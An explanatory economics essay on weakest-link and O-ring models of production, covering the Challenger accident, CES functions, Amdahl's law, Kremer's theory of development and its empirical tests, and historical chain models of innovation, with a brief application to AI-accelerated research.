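# Weakest-link models of innovation and productivity, from the O-ring theory to the chain view of discovery

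## How output depends on its parts: product, average, minimum and maximum

Weakest-link models describe work in which many steps must go right, so the least reliable or slowest step limits the result. Economists first used these models to explain why some countries are much richer than others. More recently, they have used them to study how much artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up science if it does some research tasks very well and others hardly at all. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

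The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber rings called O-rings should have kept hot gas from leaking out. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F lower than at the next coldest launch. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape, and a squeezed O-ring is five times as responsive at 75°F as at 30°F. Gas leaked through the joint and became a flame that breached the external fuel tank. No other element of the shuttle contributed. The main engines ran normally until their fuel supply failed, and the investigators found no flight hardware that was outside its design limits when it reached the launch site.

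Whether one bad part limits the whole or the good parts make up for it depends on the rule by which the parts combine. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the Challenger accident to illustrate a class of production in which one bad part can ruin the whole. Many other things survive a bad part. A car with a broken radio still drives, and a publisher with nine failed novels and one bestseller has still had a good year.

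### Five rules for two inputs

If a product needs two equally important inputs, one at level 1 and the other at level 100, its output depends heavily on the rule that combines them. The arithmetic mean gives 50.5, because the strong input offsets the weak one. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together, gives 10. The harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals (1 and 0.01), gives about 2. Under a minimum rule output is 1, and under a maximum rule it is 100.

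One formula contains all five cases. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ of equal weight, output is

Y = (½·x₁^θ + ½·x₂^θ)^(1/θ)

Economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. It entered economics in a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs their collaboration from archives. Statisticians know the function as the power mean. Charles Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, uses that equivalence to show that a lower exponent puts more weight on whatever the firm does worst. Charles Jones writes the exponent as η. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes it as θ and calls it the bottleneck parameter. This section uses θ because it is more convenient here.

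The same property has an older measure, the elasticity of substitution, σ. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933, according to the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. It tells how readily a producer swaps one input for another when their relative price changes. With σ = ½, if machine time becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising firm uses only about 5% more machine time per hour of labour. The two scales convert directly:

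σ = 1/(1 − θ), or equivalently θ = (σ − 1)/σ

| Rule | θ | σ | Output from 1 and 100 | Output if the 100 grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +∞ | no useful meaning | 100 | no limit |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | infinite | 50.5 | no limit |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | ½ | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Above θ = 1 the conversion formula returns a negative elasticity. Charles Jones notes the oddity and keeps the case anyway, because it describes superstar markets, where only the top performer counts.)

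The last column matters most for the argument about AI, and its results depend on whether σ is below 1. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, θ is negative, so a larger input adds a smaller term to the sum inside the brackets. At θ = −1, an input of 100 adds 0.005 (half of 0.01), an input of a million adds half a millionth, and an infinite input adds nothing. The weak input's term does not change, so output can never exceed 2. This is what economists generally mean by weak links, and *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) equates the phrase with σ < 1. Benjamin Jones applies the idea to research and finds a finite "speed limit" on progress for every negative θ, even when machines are infinitely productive at the tasks they do.

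With inputs of 1 and 100, the gain from doubling one of them depends on which mean determines output. Under the harmonic mean, doubling the weak input raises output by 98%, while doubling the strong one raises it by 0.5%. Under the arithmetic mean, doubling the weak input adds about 1% and doubling the strong one about 99%. Under the geometric mean (σ = 1), doubling either input adds 41%, so neither is more of a bottleneck than the other, even though one is 100 times larger.

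The ceiling on output can be very high. In the two-input example with the weak input stuck at 1, output can't exceed 2 when θ = −1. The ceiling rises to 4 at θ = −½, where σ is two-thirds, and to 1,024 at θ = −0.1, where σ is about 0.91. For most purposes, a ceiling of 1,024 is too high to matter. People who agree that research has weak links can therefore disagree enormously about what follows, because the consequences depend on how far below 1 the elasticity lies. That has to be measured and can't be inferred from examples like the space shuttle.

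In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) applied the minimum and maximum rules to public goods, such as flood protection, which everyone in a community enjoys whoever pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of what individuals supplied. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest single contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when many people try for one overwhelming prize and any of them might secure it. Communities tend to supply too little of a public good because each member waits for the others, and Hirshleifer showed that the weakest-link rule eases this problem while the best-shot rule makes it worse. Cornes and Hartley (2006) later analysed such contributions under a generalized CES form, so both literatures use the same family of formulas.

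### Chains of success rates

The Challenger disaster suggests a multiplicative rule, which the table omits. If a product works only when every task succeeds, and failures are independent, its chance of working is the tasks' success rates multiplied together. Ten tasks that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed together only 60% of the time. At 99% each, they all succeed about 90% of the time. An improvement of four percentage points per task, which would be hard to notice in any one task, therefore raises the output of working products by about half.

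A product of this kind can be much lower than its lowest factor. The minimum of ten rates of 95% is 95%, but their product is 60%. The forum essay *Chains, Bottlenecks and Optimization* misses this when it applies the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link to arguments, and advises giving every link but the weakest a weight of roughly zero. One commenter replied with the example of an argument of 100 steps, each 99% certain, which holds only 37% of the time even though no single step is weak.

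These calculations assume that parts fail independently. If ten 95% tasks always fail together, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. Shared failures raise the reliability of a chain but lower that of a system with backups. Two independent seals that each hold 90% of the time would together hold 99% of the time, since both must fail before gas escapes. Redundancy therefore turns a weakest-link problem into something close to a best-shot one, but only if the parts do not fail for the same reason. The joint that failed on Challenger had two O-rings so that the second would seal if the first did not. But tests showed that pressure inside the motor bent the joint and widened the gap, which could loosen the second ring just when it might be needed. In December 1982, as the Presidential Commission recounts, NASA removed the joint from the category of systems with a backup and listed a leak past the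 first ring as a "single-failure point". Several managers continued to believe that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

### Two different ceilings

The O-ring theory and the CES formula put different limits on progress, for different reasons. Writers on AI and growth often move from one to the other as though the limits were the same.

When output is the product of the success rates in a chain, perfecting one link multiplies output by 1 divided by that link's current rate. No rate can exceed 1, so this is the most that repairing the link can achieve. Perfecting a link that works 90% of the time raises output by 11%, while perfecting one that works 10% of the time multiplies output by ten. This reliability ceiling does not depend on how well the other links work.

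If each number in the product measures how much a task adds to the value of the result, with no upper bound, making one task a thousand times better raises output a thousandfold, and output keeps rising as long as that task improves. The product has the same elasticity of substitution as the geometric mean, exactly σ = 1. Kremer's version has a limit because it defines a worker's skill as the expected share of its maximum value that a good retains after the worker performs a task, and a share cannot exceed one.

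With σ below 1, the limit comes from complementarity: the tasks depend on one another. Even if a laboratory increased the output of one task forever, total output would stay under a ceiling set by the tasks it had not improved. The gain from improving one task also depends on the state of the others, which is not true in the chain of rates. The argument that an AI with unlimited ability at half of all research tasks would add little to science requires this second kind of ceiling. The shuttle is not an example of it, because the limit there is that an O-ring can do no better than seal perfectly. The number of hypotheses or computer simulations a laboratory can produce has no such natural maximum.

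Charles Jones describes Kremer's model as one in which inputs combine by the minimum rule, which slightly blurs the distinction between the minimum and the product. The description fits the quantities of tasks, since each restaurant meal needs both cooking and serving, and extra serving cannot replace missing cooking. It does not fit the tasks' success rates, which multiply. Kremer also assumes that more workers cannot replace better ones within a single chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the job of one good chef.

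### Slow steps

A step can also be a weak link because it is slow, rather than because it goes wrong, and the two problems have different remedies. Two slow typists can do the work of one fast typist, but two careless inspectors may not do the work of one careful inspector. The distinction matters less when people can detect a failure and easily try again, which was impossible for Challenger's crew. For example, a chemical synthesis that works one time in ten takes ten attempts on average, so its unreliability becomes a delay.

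For speed, whether to use the harmonic mean or the minimum depends on whether the tasks are done in turn or at the same time. A worker who alternates between two tasks, one at a rate of 100 an hour and the other at 1 an hour, spends 36 seconds on the first and an hour on the second. That makes 1.98 tasks an hour, the harmonic mean from the table. If each task has its own worker and both work at once, the line finishes one item an hour, which is the minimum.

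The best-known statement of the first case comes from computing. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that engineers could make computers much faster by wiring many processors together. About 40% of the instructions in typical production runs were for managing data, and these had to be run in sequence. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even if extra processors made everything else instantaneous, data management would limit the total speedup to a factor of five to seven. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted without nearly equal gains in sequential speed.

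Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears Amdahl's name says that if a share p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The Saylor Academy gives the standard illustration, in which 95% of a program can run in parallel and the remaining 5% cannot. If the job takes 20 hours, one of those hours will remain however many processors share the other 19, so the gain never exceeds a factor of 20. Speeding up the parallel part tenfold yields a factor of 6.9. A research version appears in Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

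The law's weakness as a forecast is that it holds the job fixed. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a 2007 note printed with Amdahl's paper, observed that larger problems can shrink the sequential share to almost nothing, which makes very large numbers of processors efficient. Users who had a thousand processors ran simulations that nobody would have attempted before. Similarly, a laboratory with one very fast step may choose questions that rely heavily on that step, provided such questions are worth answering. Amdahl himself did not think bottlenecks were permanent. He wrote that it was hard to foresee how designers would get past those in sequential machines, and that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks". But he added that designers had overcome each earlier obstacle in turn.

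## Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production and development

Kremer used the multiplicative rule to ask how modest differences between workers could produce very large differences between countries. According to World Bank figures from 1990, income per head in the United States was 20 times that of Bangladesh after adjusting for prices, and more than 100 times at market exchange rates. A shortage of machinery could not easily explain such gaps. Robert Lucas had calculated that if India were poorer only because it had less capital, an extra unit of capital would produce 58 times as much there as in the United States, a return investors would be unlikely to ignore. Differences in skill also seemed too small to explain how much output varied between workers. Gregory Clark had found that in the early twentieth century one New England cotton worker did as much work as 2.3 Germans or nearly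 six Indians on the same equipment.

### The production function

A firm makes its product in n tasks, with one worker on each. Kremer writes q for a worker's skill, the expected share of the product's full value that survives the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product. It can equally describe someone who always leaves the product worth 95% of its full value. Workers make mistakes independently of one another, and expected output is

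y = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

Here k is the capital the firm rents, α is capital's share of income, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. As in standard models, more capital raises output with diminishing returns, and one machine is as good as another. But extra workers can't make up for poor ones within a production line, although the firm can copy the whole line as often as it likes.

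### Why good workers end up together

Suppose a product requires two tasks and sells for 1 if both are done perfectly, and ignore capital. Two workers have a skill level, q, of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.5. If firms pair workers of equal skill, expected output is 0.81 from the stronger pair and 0.25 from the weaker pair, for a total of 1.06. If each firm hires one of each, each pair's expected output is 0.45, for a total of 0.90. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the skill gap, so pairing workers of equal skill gives higher expected output whenever the two skill levels differ.

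Firms reach this arrangement by bidding for workers, without anyone planning it. A firm that employs a 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by filling its other post with a second 0.9 worker instead of a 0.5 worker. A firm that employs a 0.5 worker would gain only 0.20 by doing the same, so the first firm outbids it. The same reasoning works for any number of tasks, because the gain from hiring a better worker always rises with the skill of that worker's colleagues. Gary Becker had used this property, which economists call a positive cross derivative, to explain why people tend to marry partners like themselves. In Kremer's equilibrium, all workers within a firm have the same q, but q differs between firms.

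The result depends on how the workers' contributions combine. If they added up, every pairing would give the same total. If the second worker is a backup for the first, as in Kremer's example of two people assigned to fly an aeroplane, it is best to pair good workers with weak ones. Suppose a flight succeeds when either person does the job. A crew of two good workers succeeds with a probability of 0.99 and a crew of two weak ones with a probability of 0.75, so on average 1.74 of their two flights succeed. Two mixed crews each succeed with a probability of 0.95, which raises the average to 1.90.

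### Why wages rise so steeply

When everyone in a firm has the same skill q, output per worker is proportional to qⁿ, where n is the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, a firm whose workers have a q of 0.95 keeps on average 36% of its product's full value, while a firm whose workers have a q of 0.90 keeps 12%. Competition leaves neither firm any profit, so wages also differ by a factor of about 3, although the better workers are less than 6% more likely to do a task properly.

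Capital widens the gap. A mistake wastes the machine time that went into the product, so it pays to give more capital to people who make fewer mistakes. When every firm chooses its capital to maximise profit, the wage becomes

w(q) ∝ q^(n/(1 − α))

The exponent, n/(1 − α), is the elasticity of wages with respect to skill, so a 1% rise in skill raises the wage by roughly that percentage. With n = 20 and α = 1/3, the exponent is 30, and the wage ratio between the 0.95 and 0.90 workers grows from about 3 to about 5. The better firm also uses about five times as much capital. Kremer uses this to answer Lucas, who had asked why capital does not flow from rich countries to poor ones. With the same numbers, workers in one country need to be only about 10.5% more skilled than those in another to earn 20 times as much.

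That difference in skill can look small or large depending on how one describes it. A worker with a q of 0.95 is 5.6% more reliable than one with a q of 0.90, but also makes half as many mistakes. The number of tasks, n, has no natural unit either. Kremer points out that a waiter can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a q of about 0.99 each. The second way of counting triples n and shrinks the differences in q to match, though the restaurant is the same. So an economist can't use the formula to predict how steeply wages should rise just by counting the tasks in a car factory. The economist would have to measure the number of tasks and the reliability of each together, which Kremer does not attempt in the 1993 paper.

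When a whole economy is weak at a task, output falls and people have less reason to train for other tasks. If skill at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, halved everywhere, output would fall by 75%, and so would the reward for skill in every other task. Some firms can work around the problem by making their own inputs. McDonald's arranged its own beef production in Russia because it could neither buy good enough beef there nor import it. But making inputs lengthens a firm's own chain of tasks, so more can go wrong. The market may never fix weak links such as bad roads, policing or electricity, because these are public goods.

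### Late stages, longer chains and hidden skill

In the basic model, all the tasks happen at once, so a mistake in one wastes the work done in the others. But many processes run in stages, so workers can throw out a failed item before anyone spends more time on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. If the result was acceptable, Rembrandt then painted the face and hands.

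In such a process the best workers take the late stages, because a mistake there destroys an item that already contains a great deal of work. A two-stage example with the same 0.9 and 0.5 workers shows how this saves skilled labour. If weak workers start 100 items, 50 survive, and 50 good workers then turn them into 45 finished products. If good workers start the 100 items, 90 survive, and 90 weak workers also finish 45. The second arrangement needs twice as many good workers for the same output, and only ten fewer weak ones. This implies that countries with skilled workforces will specialise in goods with expensive inputs and leave primary production to others. Kremer notes that El Salvador had a twelfth as much arable land per person as Canada, yet agriculture made up 19% of its output, against 3% of Canada's.

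Firms can also choose how many tasks to attempt. A farmer can simply scatter seed, or can build terraces, dig irrigation ditches, raise seedlings in a nursery and hedge on the futures market. Kremer assumes that a more complex method yields more value per task if everything goes right, with diminishing returns. An extra task is worth adding as long as the proportional gain in value per task exceeds the proportional loss from one more chance of error. Firms whose workers seldom fail can therefore use methods with more tasks. Suppose the value per task grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The best number of tasks would then be about five for workers who fail 10% of the time, ten for those who fail 5% of the time, and fifty for those who fail 1% of the time. Splitting a job between two people does not count as adding a task here, since it creates no new way to go wrong. Consistent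 with the model, rich countries tend to make aircraft and poor ones textiles. Christopher Clague, whose work Kremer cites, found poor countries relatively less efficient in industries that use many kinds of input.

The last variant drops the assumption that workers can always find their equals. Sometimes there are too few of them nearby: Fred Astaire came from Omaha, Nebraska, and Ginger Rogers from Independence, Missouri, and they had to go to New York to meet. Kremer thought it probably more important that employers can't see skill directly. In this version they see only a test score and group together workers with the same score. The wage is then proportional to

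t^(λn) · q̄^((1 − λ)n)

where t is the worker's own score, q̄ is the typical skill in the population, and λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. When tests are perfect, λ is 1 and workers earn the full return on their own skill. When tests are noisy, employers partly judge each worker by the average, so some of the benefit of one person's schooling goes to other people's wages. People then choose less education than would be best for everyone, and a subsidy can make the whole population better off.

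Education also pays better when other people are educated, since a skilled worker gains more from skilled colleagues. A small subsidy for education therefore has a multiplied effect, because when some people study more, others have a reason to do the same. If this effect is strong enough, several equilibria are possible. Two countries with identical people could settle at different levels of schooling because their citizens expect different things of one another. An ethnic group could similarly remain at a low level of schooling if employers expect little of its members and pay them so little extra for higher test scores that studying isn't worth the cost. Kremer was unsure how much racial discrimination in the United States this explains. There can't be more than one equilibrium if education has diminishing returns throughout when matching is perfect.

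### The facts Kremer offered in support

In the 1993 paper, Kremer listed ten broad facts about economies and showed that each follows from some part of the model. He did not include a statistical test.

| Fact | Part of the model that yields it |
|---|---|
| Wages and productivity differ enormously between rich and poor countries | Steep wages |
| Within an industry, firms differ in the skill of their workers and the quality of their products | Matching |
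| Wages in different occupations within a firm rise and fall together | Matching |
| Firms turn some applicants away instead of hiring everyone at a suitable wage | Matching |
| Incomes are skewed, with a long tail of high earners | Multiplication of skills |
| Poor countries devote more of their output to primary production | Sequential stages |
| Workers earn more in industries with expensive inputs | Sequential stages |
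| Rich countries specialise in complicated products | Choice of how many tasks |
| Firms are larger in rich countries | Choice of how many tasks |
| Larger firms pay higher wages | Choice of how many tasks |

Most of these facts have other plausible explanations. Matching would explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local banks, but so would pressure for fairness within the firm, or an industry that shares its profits with its staff. Kremer granted that each fact could have a variety of causes and based his case on all ten together. Together they support the model less than they seem to, because Kremer knew them in advance and none of them would be surprising if the model were false. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell admire Kremer's paper but remark that it "occasionally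 threatens to explain everything and therefore, maybe, not enough".

Benzell first offered basketball as an example of the best players wanting to play together. Fradkin countered that the league's superstars are spread across many teams, because a star playing with four other stars has less to do.

### Do similar workers really cluster?

Economists can now check the matching prediction directly, using records that link workers to their employers. In *Firms and Skills*, Håkanson, Lindqvist and Vlachos (2021) used cognitive test scores that the Swedish military collected from almost all men at around age 18, before employers or universities could influence the results. They linked the scores to employment records for men aged 30 to 35 at private firms with at least ten employees. Differences between firms accounted for 17.1% of the variation in cognitive skill in 1986 and 24.1% in 2008. Much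 of the increase came from able workers moving into information technology, and workers within manufacturing firms also became more similar in skill.

Under perfect matching the share would be 100%, so even in 2008 Swedish firms were far from Kremer's equilibrium. But the comparison is a little unfair, because errors in the test scores exaggerate the differences inside firms, and because q measures how well people do their own jobs rather than how well they do on tests. An excellent secretary at a law firm need not score as high on a logic test as the firm's excellent lawyers.

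Studies based on pay show the same trend. In *Firming Up Inequality*, Song, Price and colleagues (2019) found that two-thirds of the rise in the variance of American earnings between 1978 and 2013 occurred between firms, because of changes in who worked where. About half of this came from high earners becoming more likely to work at high-paying firms, and about half from high earners becoming more likely to work with one another. The second change more closely matches the O-ring prediction. In *Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend*, Bagger, Elholm and colleagues (2026) separated each Danish wage into a part that follows the worker from job to job and a part that belongs to the firm. The correlation between the two rose from 0.06 in 1980 to 0.18 in 2019, which is still low. Individual firms hardly changed, but employment moved from firms where the two parts matched poorly to firms where they matched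 well. Surviving firms accounted for 60% of this shift, and firms opening and closing accounted for the other 40%. Bagger and colleagues caution that neither part of the wage cleanly measures productivity. For example, a firm may pay well because the work is unpleasant.

Even perfect sorting of workers by skill would be evidence only that tasks depend on one another, not that small differences in skill have huge effects. Kremer shows that similar workers match under any symmetric production function with a positive cross derivative, including functions under which wages do not rise steeply. If output followed the geometric mean of the workers' skills instead of their product, the two 0.9 workers would still end up together, but they would earn only 1.8 times as much as the 0.5 workers, in proportion to their skill. Kremer called the choice between increasing and decreasing returns an empirical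 question whose answer presumably differs by industry.

A more demanding test is whether firms with similarly skilled workers are more productive. In *Skill Dispersion and Firm Productivity*, Iranzo, Schivardi and Tosetti (2008) found that productivity in Italian manufacturing was lower where production workers and other staff differed in skill, as the O-ring theory implies. But it was higher where skills varied more within each of those groups, which is the opposite of what the theory implies.

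The type of industry may explain some of the disagreement. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2019), in *Skill Complementarity in Production Technology*, studied 36,523 Danish manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2007. They combined workers' skills with a power mean, the same formula as the CES function, and estimated its exponent. An exponent below 1 means a firm gains from hiring people of similar skill, and one above 1 means it gains from a mixture. They estimated one exponent for industries where surveys of workers suggested that jobs depended heavily on other people, and another for the remaining industries. The first was about −1.5, between the harmonic mean and the minimum. The second was about 3.75, well past the arithmetic mean towards the maximum. Chemicals, rubber and plastics usually fell in the first group, and metals in the second.

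The evidence that two groups exist is stronger than the evidence for which industries belong to each. Stoyanov and Zubanov ran 40 versions of the analysis, and only 13 of the 50 industries landed in the same group every time. An industry fell in the O-ring group 78% of the time when they measured dependence with the survey question on the importance of communication, but 18% of the time when they used the question on teamwork. Like Iranzo and colleagues, they inferred skill from wages.

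In *Superstar Teams*, Freund suggests why workers may have come to depend more on one another. In the model, a team does best when its members excel at different tasks but have similar overall talent. As workers specialise, a weak colleague reduces the team's output more, because nobody else on the team can do that colleague's tasks well. In a version of the model fitted to German data, growing specialisation since the mid-1980s explains a significant share of the rise in wage inequality between firms.

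### Matching along supply chains

If one bad component can ruin a product, a careful manufacturer should want careful suppliers as well as careful staff. Demir, Fieler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *O-Ring Production Networks*, using Turkish tax records that show who sold to whom. Their sample covers 77,418 manufacturers in 2015, and they used a firm's average wage as a proxy for its workers' skill. Among firms in the same industry and province, those that paid 10% higher wages had suppliers that paid about 2.5% more. About 59% of this relationship came from high-wage firms choosing different suppliers, and 41% from how they divided spending among their suppliers. Suppliers in the top fifth by wage received 43% of the spending by buyers in the bottom fifth, and 83% of the spending by buyers in the top fifth.

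A correlation of this kind could arise without any O-ring effect, for instance if profitable firms both pay well and buy from well-known suppliers. Demir and colleagues therefore studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. For each product that a Turkish firm already sold to a rich country in 2011, they measured how much that country's imports of the product from everywhere except Turkey had grown by 2015, which the firm could hardly have caused. Firms that met stronger demand raised their wages, and so did their suppliers and customers. The workers they added had earned more in 2011 than their existing workers, and the trading partners they added had paid higher wages that year than their existing partners. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows firms changing partners in the predicted direction after an outside change in demand.

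A 5% rise in a single firm's export demand raised its average wage by only 0.21%. Demir and colleagues then simulated the same rise for all exporters at once, using a model of the whole network. Average wages rose by 1.2%, about nine times as much as in a version of the model where every firm valued the quality of its inputs equally. Upgrading is more profitable when suppliers and customers are upgrading too, which is the multiplier from Kremer's account of education, operating between firms. The factor of nine is a simulation result that no one has observed in the records.

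### Garett Jones's objection and the foolproof sector

Incomes differ much more between countries than within them. Kremer saw a difficulty in explaining this by skill, since it is not clear why skill should also differ much more between countries. Imperfect matching could partly explain it, because people aim for the middle of their own country's skill range, where most workers are and partners are easiest to find. This narrows the differences in skill within each country.

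Garett Jones sharpened the objection in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, arguing that the same difference in skill seems to matter far more for a country than for a person. Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko had found that national scores in mathematics and science predicted large differences in economic growth. Yet immigrants to the United States from high-scoring countries earned only modestly more than those from low-scoring ones. Jones reports a similar pattern for IQ. A person with one more IQ point earns about 1% more on average, while a country whose average IQ is one point higher produces 6% to 7% more per worker. If all production followed the O-ring rule, small differences in skill should also produce huge pay gaps within a country.

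The proposed solution adds a second kind of work, the "foolproof" sector, which includes gardening, cleaning and routine legal business. In this sector, two mediocre workers can replace one excellent worker, and output depends on the total amount of skill, with diminishing returns. The O-ring sector works as in Kremer's model. Skilled workers can move freely between the sectors, so they must earn the same in both.

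Suppose skilled workers have a q of 1 and unskilled workers a q of 0.9, and O-ring products need two tasks. Ignoring capital, a pair of unskilled workers in the O-ring sector would produce 81% as much as a skilled pair, and each would earn 81% of the skilled wage. In the foolproof sector, an unskilled worker produces 90% as much as a skilled worker and earns 90% of the skilled wage, so unskilled workers go there. Pay within the country is therefore proportional to skill. But in a country whose best workers have a q of 0.9, the O-ring wage is 81% of the richer country's, and it sets the level of pay for everyone. Capital and longer chains widen the wage gap between countries but not within them. The elasticity of wages with respect to skill is therefore 1 within a country and n/(1 − α) between countries.

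If the IQ evidence is sound, the chain needs only four or five tasks, far fewer than the 20 used above, to produce an elasticity of 6 or 7 between countries when α is a third. But the evidence is shaky. The national averages come from a dataset by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen that other researchers have heavily criticised for its small and unrepresentative samples. The school tests are more solid, but rich countries can afford better schools and healthier childhoods, which improve scores on both kinds of test. Some of the apparent effect of skill on income will therefore come from income raising skill.

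The conference version of the paper also includes a simulation in which a country with a skill level of 1 is 32 times as rich as one with a skill level of 0.7. That figure deserves little weight, partly because Garett Jones chose a chain of 3.8 tasks to produce it. The O-ring sectors of the two countries differ only sixfold, and Jones attributes the rest to skilled workers in the poorer country moving into less productive foolproof jobs. The model's assumptions seem to rule this out. Skilled wages are equal in the two sectors, and labour receives the same share of output in each, so output per skilled worker must also be equal, and moving workers between sectors can't widen the gap. The main result, that skill has a small effect within a country and a large one between countries, does not depend on the simulation.

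The model has consequences for migration that Kremer's does not. When a few unskilled immigrants arrive, they take foolproof jobs, some skilled workers return to the O-ring sector, and nobody's wage changes. As Collins (2013) puts it in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, an extra low-skilled worker adds something and need not ruin anyone else's work. Wages stay unchanged only while some skilled workers remain in foolproof jobs. If there are enough unskilled workers to push all the skilled ones out, skilled and unskilled wages are no longer linked and inequality grows. If there are even more, some of them form their own O-ring sector, with lower pay. Kremer's result, that small differences in skill bring large differences in pay even between neighbours, holds in the special case of a country with many workers at every skill level.

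Neither model shows that skill is the main reason some countries are poor, since institutions, policy and natural resources also differ. Fradkin and Benzell see a 60% to 70% chance that close dependence between tasks is the leading explanation for the similarity of wages within firms, but only a 25% to 30% chance that it is the leading explanation for income gaps between countries. Rereading the paper changed their estimates only a little.

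## Historical accounts of discovery as a chain of stages

Kremer's model describes a production line whose tasks are known in advance. Historians of technology have a similar idea, the chain view of discovery, in which a finding becomes useful only by passing through linked stages, so the least developed stage limits how quickly this happens. No single author seems to have coined the phrase. The idea goes by several names, and its proponents disagree about what the stages are and which comes first.

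### From the linear model to the chain-linked model

In the oldest version, basic research leads to applied work, then to production, then to sales, with nothing flowing back. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, calls this "linear model" the first theory of technological innovation. Vannevar Bush, who organised American science during the Second World War, gave an influential statement of it in 1946: "New products and new processes do not appear full-grown." Bush wrote that they rest on principles that come from pure research. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, quotes the passage and adds that historians' research did not support it, though people seeking money for pure science still repeated it.

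Kline and Rosenberg (1986), in *An Overview of Innovation*, argue that innovation usually starts without new research. Engineers mostly use what they and their colleagues already know, and turn to research only when that runs out. In Bush's account, by contrast, basic research would often set the pace, because nothing else could start without it. Kline and Rosenberg cite a large tabulation of successful innovations, in which almost three-quarters began with a perceived market need and a quarter with a technical opportunity. In 1991 Rosenberg wrote that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead", a line reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022).

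Kline and Rosenberg proposed a "chain-linked model" instead. Its "central-chain-of-innovation" begins with a design and runs through testing, redesign and production to marketing. Science lies alongside the chain, and engineers can draw on it at any point. Someone trying to build a cleaner carburettor, for example, would first look for an existing device, then ask colleagues, read the literature and consult experts, and start new research only if all of that failed. Problems can also send work back to earlier stages, as when a test exposes a fault in the design or customers want something the designers did not expect. Some problems lead to new scientific research, as when Ludwig Prandtl's work on the flow of air over wings gave rise to a new branch of mathematics.

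These feedback loops complicate the idea of a slowest stage. Suppose a design takes one week, a test takes four, and a product needs five rounds of both. The work takes 25 weeks, and instant design would save only five of them. But if better designs passed after two rounds, the total would fall to ten weeks, even though each round would take just as long. An improvement early in the chain can therefore reduce the total time spent in a slow later stage if the work has to go through that stage fewer times.

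The stage that holds up an innovation can be economic rather than technical. Chemists had largely completed the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was so cheap between the wars that the synthetic kind became worth producing only when the Second World War cut off natural supplies. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747, but its fuel cost at least 15 times as much per passenger-mile, by Kline and Rosenberg's figures, and too few people would pay the difference.

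The chain also continues after a product first works. Kline and Rosenberg cite John Enos's study of four new processes in oil refining. Introducing the processes reduced costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and later improvements to them reduced costs considerably faster.

### Imbalances and reverse salients

Rosenberg (1969) had earlier argued, in *The Direction of Technological Change*, that imbalances between connected parts often show inventors what to work on, whereas a general desire to lower costs does not. For example, someone with a good amplifier and a poor loudspeaker has reason to replace the loudspeaker next. In the English cotton industry, John Kay's flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. Better spinning machines then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright's power loom eventually followed. Rosenberg called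 such episodes "compulsive sequences".

The best-documented example in the paper is high-speed steel, a new alloy for cutting tools. Frederick Taylor and colleagues exhibited it in Paris in 1900, where it cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute. The previous maximum for heavy cuts had been 18 to 22. Ordinary lathes could neither run that fast nor withstand the strain, so a factory that bought the new tool but kept its old lathe gained little of the possible four- or fivefold increase in speed. Over the next decade, manufacturers rebuilt the frames, drives and controls of their machines. Some changes, such as gears that let an operator change speed by moving a lever, went well beyond what the steel required. Rosenberg concluded that the size of a discovery need not be related to the size of the problem that prompted it.

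The historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging component a "reverse salient", after a section of an advancing military front that has fallen behind. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, traces the term to an article Hughes published in 1976. Hughes developed the idea in a 1983 history of electric power, whose main example is Thomas Edison's direct-current system. Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying New York's financial district in 1882. According to Long and Nilsson (2007), it had six 100-kilowatt dynamos, each able to light 1,200 bulbs.

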